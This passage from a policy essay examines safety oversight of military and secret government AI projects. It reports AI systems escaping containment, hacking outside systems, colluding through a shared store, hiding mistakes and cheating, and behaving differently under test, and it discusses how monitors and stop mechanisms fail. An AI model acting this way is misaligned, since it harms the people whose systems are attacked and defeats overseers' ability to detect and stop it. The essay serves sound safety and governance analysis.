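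Michael also said, rightly, that relying on one model was a mistake, whichever company made it. With several suppliers, the department can keep working if one fails or withdraws. But it also has to learn each model's faults, and new versions of each arrive every few months.

### What the October 2026 audit found

On 14 October 2026 GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The review traces the policy to ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020. A memo in May 2021 added six tenets on matters such as oversight and testing, and a plan in 2022 turned them into 64 tasks. None of this is binding as a formal instruction would be. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," the audit's director, Alissa Czyz, told NPR in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always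 followed, report shows* (2026).

The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the five armed services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Most of the answers below come from that article.

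| Subject | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the responsible AI tenets |
| Monitoring after deployment | Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs, and three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, and four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
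| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

Some of these projects were at an early stage, which may explain a few of the gaps. Even so, the four offices that had found no operational risks may not have looked very hard, so they deserve more attention than the six that had found some.

By February 2026, the department's AI office had reports of 378 AI uses, and its officials thought the true number was probably higher. The survey covered fewer than 3% of those uses, and GAO warned that its results may not apply to the rest. Even if the auditors had picked the ten uses at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The respondents were also describing their own work, and answered before Hegseth told everyone to move faster.

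A Marine Corps respondent said that the department's responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. An Air Force respondent said that the service had too little information about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of companies' proprietary models. A team on a secret project may therefore lack both the tools for assessing a model and the information those tools need, while secrecy prevents it from asking most outside experts.

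The department's Responsible AI Division had permission for ten posts, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026, or one person for every 126 reported uses. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. A council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials in four components said it could have helped with problems they had during that period. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

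GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and deal with the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI staffing and cooperation. In an email, the department agreed with both new recommendations, but it had acted on neither by 22 October and did not answer when NPR asked for a date. Both recommendations are sensible, but a fully staffed division with a well-run council would still have no power to stop an unsafe project.

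### Who does the checking

The AI office's job is to spread AI through the department and oversee its responsible use. In November 2024 the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the office was late with its AI policy and that others in the department were unclear about its role. In August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved the office from his direct supervision to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, who led the office's predecessor, thought the move signalled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. Supporters of the move expected it to connect research with deployment. The bigger problem for safety is that the office now answers to the official who oversees the fast projects and the waiver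 board.

On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the new name does not signify a technical advance. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's new website names only two officials, fewer than earlier versions did. Spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme, but an anonymous source said that its director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were vacant. A contractor or soldier who notices a fault in a system needs to know who is accountable for it, and that person's name is seldom a military secret.

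Independent testers provide another check. The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983, reports to both the secretary and Congress on whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half. The office focuses mostly on large weapon programmes, so it may never examine a chatbot the department buys as a service. The services have their own testers, who face the same pressure to field new models within 30 days.

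The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests companies' models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyber attacks. Companies take part voluntarily, and the centre does not license models or approve their military use.

### The rules for military AI

The best-known American rule is the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must approve most new weapons that select and attack targets on their own, both before development and before deployment, and developers must test them realistically. The deputy secretary can waive the approvals when there is an urgent military need. Congress has required the department to report changes to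 the directive and to report regularly on autonomous weapons until 2029.

The directive covers weapons, but not cyber tools or models that summarise intelligence or suggest targets for a person to approve. If an analyst accepts nearly every suggestion, the model's errors can have much the same effect as those of an autonomous weapon. The Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, and because the directive is department policy, the board appears able to waive parts of it.

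The framework accompanying President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to test, monitor and keep a list of "high-impact" systems. The memorandum's status has been uncertain since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it and told his national security adviser to review all national security memoranda issued since 2021. Outsiders cannot tell which of its safeguards agencies still apply to classified systems. Hegseth's strategy separately ordered the AI office to bring all the department's existing AI guidance into line with his own.

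### Where civilian rules stop

Several civilian rules make organisations disclose what AI they use or what has gone wrong with it. Most of them exempt military work.

| Rule | What it requires | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Agencies list their AI uses | The defence department is exempt |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
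| California's frontier AI law | Large developers publish safety plans, and all frontier developers report critical incidents | Risks from lawful federal activity, and direct conflicts with federal contracts |

GAO noted the exemption from the federal inventory in a review of how agencies use generative AI. The department compiles its own list, but GAO found in 2022 that the list left out classified activities. The latest count of 378 uses may therefore provide little information about classified work.

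The EU exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private company operates the system, but it ends if anyone also uses the system for a civilian purpose. Companies that sell powerful general-purpose models in Europe have separate duties under the law. Selling a copy to an army does not remove those duties, and the company's European regulator can still ask about the civilian version.

California's AI safety law, which took effect in January 2026, normally requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Such incidents include a death or injury from a loss of control over a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If this kind of deception happened on a classified network, the developer might never hear of it, because the operators could not lawfully tell uncleared staff. If cleared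 staff did learn of it, classification rules and the contract could stop them from reporting it to the state. The same fault might be present in the public version of the model, and nobody responsible for that version would know to look for it.

### The White House talks of August 2026

Governments can also set safety conditions through private agreements with companies. Tucker (2026) reported on 5 August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Members of Congress attacked the government's approach as "ad-hoc", and the companies were proposing ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts.

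Some details of such measures may deserve secrecy, such as how a company detects attempts to steal its model. A government could still publish which companies have agreed to take part, who checks that they comply and what happens if they do not. Without that information, Congress and the public cannot tell whether an agreement is demanding or vague. Another reason for an independent check is that the companies are negotiating safety terms with a government they want as a customer.

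### Whether anyone reports AI incidents

The largest gap in public knowledge is whether classified programmes have any system for reporting AI incidents. One may exist in secret, but the published reporting rules would miss many of the most important events.

The armed forces must report a mishap if it causes enough damage or injury. If a model mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher and an analyst corrects it, there is no damage and usually no duty to report, although the next analyst may be less alert. Defence contractors must report cyber attacks on their networks within 72 hours, but that rule does not cover a model that gives bad advice without an attack. In April 2026 GAO reported that officials at the defence department and three other agencies were not prepared to collect lessons from buying AI, because their policies did not require it.

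Superiors may also unintentionally discourage staff from reporting problems. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. This may well teach people to use the tools, but a junior employee could hesitate to tell such a boss that the tool keeps inventing facts. Many people could notice such errors. Michael said that the number of people using commercial AI through GenAI.mil had risen from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. The department has also boasted of using AI to write reports that Congress requires, so a model's mistakes could end up in documents legislators rely on for oversight.

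The department could close part of this gap without revealing secrets. It could state whether a reporting system exists, which office receives the reports, whether people who report are protected from punishment, and how many reports arrive each year. It could also say whether it warns suppliers about faults that affect the civilian versions of their models.

### Britain and China

The British defence ministry published its main rules for AI in November 2024. The rules apply across the ministry. Its main branches must name a senior officer for responsible AI, and projects must assess their risks. The ministry enforces these rules itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian government body, tests frontier models and publishes some of the results, but it cannot stop the armed forces from using a model. Britain has no general AI law, so there is no military exemption from one. As in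 the United States, it is not publicly known whether secret projects report AI incidents to anyone outside the project.

China publishes less about its military AI. In October 2025 Reuters found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which suggests that the Chinese armed forces also buy or adapt commercial models. There is no public evidence that they have trained a frontier model in secret. China's rules on generative AI cover services for the public, and its data security law leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. Any inspectors or incident reports for military AI are therefore probably internal. China made at least one public commitment about military AI in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over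 the decision to use nuclear weapons.

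## Applying the safeguards to a secret AI project

Governments appear to rely on companies for their most capable AI models, but some Americans want a state project instead. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as people (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). Such a project would probably be secret and might be under military command. Researchers disagree about whether it would have more accidents than companies have now.

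### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. Supporters expect a government to end the commercial race, guard the models better than companies can, and give somebody clear authority to halt development.

The argument about security is strong but limited. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND Corporation research that found companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights without government help. A thief could run the model without its safeguards, so better security would prevent some accidents as well as some deliberate harm. But a government can give a company guards, vetting and warnings about spies without taking over its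 research or hiding its hazards.

A secret data centre would probably also have an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. This would help to contain a misbehaving model as well as keep out spies. But commanders would press to connect the model to intelligence databases or command systems, because it would be of limited use to them otherwise, and connecting it would remove this protection.

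Supporters are also right that competition weakens companies' promises. AI companies publish thresholds at which they would stop developing a model, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single national project could set one threshold that no domestic competitor could undercut. But it would still be racing foreign rivals, and might overestimate them. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed they had taken risks because of inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress.

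Commercial competition does not always prevent a company from halting development, either. OpenAI halted development of its models twice in three months in 2026, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The second halt lasted only 11 days, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept a long one.

The president could stop all work on a government project with one order, which no company's directors can do for a whole industry. But someone with the authority to stop work may not want to use it. The space shuttle's managers, for example, could have delayed any launch. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China. A president who sees the project as a race has a reason to overrule staff who want to pause it, and if the project is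 secret, hardly anyone would find out.

### The case against

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state trying to dominate others with AI far beyond human ability would invite sabotage. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to build such AI defeats its own purpose, because if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, the loser has a strong reason to attack before the race ends.

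Both arguments assume that a rival would notice the project and believe it was close to success. The rival would probably notice, since a frontier data centre is hard to hide. But a rival might fear a leading American company almost as much as a government project, so government control would add to existing pressure. That pressure could also cause accidents inside the project, because staff who expect sabotage may hurry and may blame an enemy for strange behaviour that comes from their own model.

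Critics of secrecy also worry that it shuts out outsiders who notice mistakes. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) describes an attack in which hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

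The victim of a similar attack from a secret project would probably also notice the intrusion, but would not know whom to contact and might reasonably suspect a foreign state. The project's operators could then miss the kind of warning that OpenAI received, and two governments could begin a dispute over an accident.

A secret AI project should be compared with the AI industry as it is, which is not fully open. California is suing OpenAI over more than 80 alleged escapes from containment (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*) and accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Still, a state official can take a company to court and demand its records. If the project were secret, the federal government could ask the same court to exclude its records altogether.

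The remaining objection is that a closed project would share less safety research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises two relevant studies. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage both an organisation's ability to deliberate and the trust that cooperation needs. Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, so a project that left safety research until the end would have little time for it.

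A government could still publish its safety research, as it published the data on accidental nuclear chain reactions. It might not, because officials who are unsure what might help an enemy tend to withhold too much. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, tentatively opposed a single Western project, mainly because they thought it would concentrate power in too few hands. They thought its effects on security and on the race with China could be good or bad.

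The benefits that supporters expect from a secret AI project come mostly from central control, while most of the added accident risk comes from secrecy. A government could get much of that control without secrecy by licensing companies, guarding their model weights and setting one threshold for all of them. If it adopted a company's current methods and classified them without changing them, accidents would probably become more likely.

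### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Both sides rely heavily on nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history, and listed the main objections to doing so. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Private companies do much of the AI research. AI is also digital and hard to detect, it changes quickly, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

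Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, and because finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is reasonable, but the review includes only works that use a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI. This favours the analogy by leaving out most people who consider it worthless.

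Organisational lessons about preventing accidents transfer to AI projects much better than engineering lessons. A manager with a deadline is tempted to waive a safety rule whether the project is building a submarine or an AI model. But the designers of nuclear weapons could rely on a part melting at a known temperature, and nobody has a comparable law for how an AI model will behave in abnormal conditions.

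AI accidents are also easier to hide. Scientists traced the Rocky Flats plutonium through soil and the Sverdlovsk anthrax through wind records and graves. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish permitted from forbidden computing. An AI accident is therefore less likely to become public than a reactor meltdown, and the absence of publicly known accidents is weaker evidence that none have happened.

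Nuclear history also suggests that rivals will find it hard to help each other with AI safety. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safeguards required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets. Condon reports that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers. An American secret project could contribute little to that exchange unless its officials had decided beforehand which facts about its accidents they could release.

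### A design for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make a centralised government AGI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether a government should start one. Several of these features match tasks that older military programmes have faced.

Technical teams would have to report on a model's dangerous abilities at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also have to report whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list or they had increased "effective compute" by a set amount. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. At the time of the proposal, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would trigger six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

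Reports would go to the project's board, chosen officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a separate risk monitoring team. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour. The State Department still holds drills that aim for less than ten minutes.

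Staff who thought a practice was dangerous could use a dissent channel. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the channel to settle disagreements, because leaders could ignore objections that were only recorded. Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews a technical objection. Ideally, the panelists should be experts from outside the objector's chain of command. The objector could stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case, and could also appeal.

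Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately by contacting one designated person. That person would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the staff member would have to justify the halt to the audit and risk monitoring teams. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt through the same person.

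A saboteur could misuse the power to stop work. Hastings-Woodhouse considers allowing staff only to request a pause, but warns that a review might take too long if a model could escape human control within minutes. Letting anybody stop the work for an hour seems better, because an hour's delay would do little harm and repeated false alarms would soon attract attention.

The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints, including the start and end of the main training, the first internal use and every grant of wider access. At each checkpoint, the team would present a safety case to the board, and work would continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts and would judge only technical safety. It would be composed like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but Congress would make its decisions binding.

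The audit team would check that people followed the rules and look for ways the safeguards could fail. The risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse separates this team from the people who manage the risks, because managers have to weigh a danger against a goal and may start to underestimate the danger. She acknowledges that a 1983 National Research Council report also called for keeping the two functions distinct but did not recommend separate staff, because separation might reduce communication between them.

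The design is based on interviews with experts in AI safety and on precedents from other fields, such as the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop a production line. Nobody has tried it as a whole. It assumes that Congress would pass the necessary law and that the project's leaders would accept long delays. It also needs tests that, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, do not exist yet. She concludes that following the rules would probably mean pausing.

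Presidents have weakened the nuclear board by leaving its seats empty. Under the proposed design, an empty board could not approve anything, so vacancies would stop the project. That gives a president a reason to fill the seats, but not necessarily with independent people. Congress would need to give members fixed terms and limit the president's power to dismiss them. It should also define a supermajority as a share of all the seats, so that two loyal members could not approve a model alone.

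### Requirements and evidence

The officials who set the 1968 limits for nuclear weapons agreed on what an accidental detonation was, but nobody has agreed on exactly what counts as a model escaping control, or on an acceptable probability of it happening. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the board set numerical limits, but expert forecasts of the risk, which the board would need to do this, vary enormously.

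Under the rule of three, it would take three million trials without an escape to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one escape attempt in a million succeeds. A weapons laboratory could never destroy that many parts in testing, but a company might be able to run that many short software tests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI already has teams of its models try to break out of their test environments. The results would hold for real tasks only if those tasks resembled the tests and the model behaved the same way in both.

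A model test is weaker evidence than a weld inspection. A weld cannot detect an inspection and stays much the same afterwards, whereas some models can tell a test from real use and may deliberately perform badly or hide unwanted behaviour during the test. Tests can also miss important behaviour when the model isn't deceptive. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its existing evaluations had failed to capture unwanted behaviour by a model designed to work alone for long periods. Staff noticed the behaviour only during limited, monitored use inside the company.

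The submarine programme's requirement for objective quality evidence still works for the equipment around a model. Engineers can record how they configured a network barrier, when they last tested the stop mechanism and who signed for each. They could draw something like the SUBSAFE boundary around everything that contains, monitors or halts the model, and refuse to start training until the records for those parts were complete. Recertification would have to be broader than for a submarine, because further training can change a model's behaviour in areas nobody meant to touch, while replacing a pipe doesn't alter the rest of the vessel.

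The weak link in a nuclear weapon is designed so that its failure disables the weapon, and the same principle applies to AI models. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's system for halting its research models also cuts off their output if the system itself becomes unavailable. This safeguard is more reassuring than a good test score because it depends less on predicting what the model will do.

Setting up a separate technical authority requires no new science, because it is a matter of how people are organised. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommended safeguards, but the company's leaders could reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw the leaders. This resembles the space shuttle's arrangement more than the submarine programme's. A secret project that hired the company's staff could easily copy its structure too, while working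 to an even tighter deadline.

In a secret AI project, safety cases are more useful as a discipline than as proof that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Even a weak safety case forces its writers to state assumptions that other people can challenge. An assessor should check that someone with no stake in the project's schedule has tried to challenge them.

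### Warnings, reports and inspectors

Unlike a cracked gear, which endangers one aircraft, a flaw in a model exists in every copy, and copies may be running on several networks and in the civilian version. The damage can also spread beyond where it began. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems in the July incident. More people therefore need a warning than in most military programmes, and some of them will have no clearance.

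Compartments create a further problem when several models share equipment. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six incidents of unwanted behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, models working on separate training samples, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged requests and answers by using an internal software store as a message board. If models in different compartments shared such a store, someone cleared for just one compartment might see only half of the exchange. This is another reason to give one safety engineer a view across compartments.

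OpenAI described these incidents without revealing how it builds its models, so AI projects can also disclose hazards without disclosing designs. This is harder when the hazard is a way out of a secure network, because an attacker may be able to use the same hole to get in. In that case, the project should immediately warn everyone who runs similar equipment and publish only after they have fixed the hole.

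Protecting people who admit mistakes would work in an AI project as it does in aviation, but it would not be enough, because a model can do something wrong without any person knowing. In other incidents that OpenAI disclosed, models concealed mistakes or left instructions for later sessions to hide evidence of cheating. Much of the reporting would therefore have to come from automatic records, like the flight data that the Army's helicopter brigade lacked near Washington. Some monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but Fortune (2026) notes research showing that this text does not always reflect the model's actual goals.

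If the project kept the model's weights and logs, investigators could put the same model in the same situation many times and change one condition at a time, an advantage that plane crash investigators don't have. The project should therefore preserve the weights and logs after any serious event, even if somebody wants to delete a dangerous model quickly.

Inspectors would be harder to find than in the nuclear field. Hastings-Woodhouse names a government testing centre and a few independent research groups as sources of experts, and thinks a national project might absorb many of the AI companies' own specialists. A general background in AI is not enough, since most of the 111 AI experts in a survey she cites had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Perhaps only a few dozen people understand the risks, have no stake in the project and hold a clearance, but this is a guess because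 nobody publishes a count. A government that might start a secret project should begin clearing suitable experts well beforehand.

A good safety record would also be weaker evidence than it is for reactors. The rule of three applies only if the next training run resembles the earlier ones. The next model is usually more capable than any before it, so past runs may provide little evidence about its safety.

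### Who would hear about an escape

An incident at OpenAI shows how much depends on who hears a warning. On 20 September 2026, a research model training on a search task was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and gained limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged this in 15 minutes. An automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

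OpenAI stopped the run. It later paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools, until 1 October. It announced the pause within a week of the event and described its safeguards more broadly in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November.

According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the network barrier and the automatic shutdown failed in the same event. Their joint failure suggests that both were unreliable or that they shared a weakness.

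The following hypothetical example places a similar event in a secret military programme. A contractor trains a model in one compartment, and a military unit runs the network in another. A second laboratory, in a third compartment, trains a different model with the same network design. The programme manager is responsible for the schedule. Real programmes may have better arrangements.

| Step | Who learned of it, or could have, at OpenAI | Who would learn of it in the imaginary programme |
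|---|---|---|
| The alarm sounds | Safety, security and research teams | The contractor's staff on duty |
| Somebody looks for the cause | Network engineers in the same company | The military network unit, once an official approves sharing the details |
| Somebody decides whether to pause | Company leaders | The programme manager, then that manager's superiors |
| Others check for the same fault | Teams working on the other top models, through the general pause | The second laboratory, only if somebody with access to both compartments thinks of it |
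| Outsiders protect themselves | Anyone who read the announcement | Probably nobody |
| Overseers ask questions | Regulators, legislators and reporters | Perhaps a few senior members of Congress |

The first delay would come when the contractor's staff looked for the cause, because they would understand only the model and the network unit would understand only the network. According to Fortune, rules that OpenAI adopted in August 2026 require its teams to pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If an official needed two hours to approve a conversation between the compartments, the staff could not find out within such a limit whether the alarm was real. They could still use the rule to stop the run, provided that it required a pause when no answer came in time.

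The programme manager would then have to tell superiors about a fault that might delay the programme. If the warning had to pass through five people to reach the second laboratory, and each had a 90% chance of passing it on promptly, it would arrive promptly only 59% of the time. Meanwhile, the second laboratory's model could be running behind the same faulty barrier.

The company that made the original model would probably not hear about it either, if its engineers lacked clearance. It might be selling a civilian version with the same tendency to look for ways around restrictions. The owner of any outside computer the model had reached would see, at most, unexplained traffic. OpenAI's September incident involved a public chatbot service, whose operator could at least read about it in the news.

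A working air gap around its data centre might let a secret programme avoid the whole event. OpenAI's openness also has limits. The company had no general industry standard for what to disclose, and staff who disagree with a decision to withhold an incident can appeal only to its leaders or its Safety Advisory Group, according to EconoTimes. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, have no such deadline. But the company also has duties that do not depend on its goodwill, such as those under European law, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it plans to comply with them.

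The imaginary programme could fix most of these delays without declassifying its model. It could give one duty engineer access to the hazard reports from all three compartments and the power to stop any of the runs. It could also write a short warning with blanks for the details, and have an official clear it in advance for the second laboratory and the supplier. A civilian cyber security agency could warn outside victims without naming the source.

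An assessor can test such arrangements with a drill. Without telling the staff on duty, the assessor triggers a false alarm late on a Saturday night, then records when the run stops and when each person on the list learns why. The list should include the second laboratory. If its staff learn of the false alarm only at the next monthly meeting, they would probably learn of a real escape just as late.
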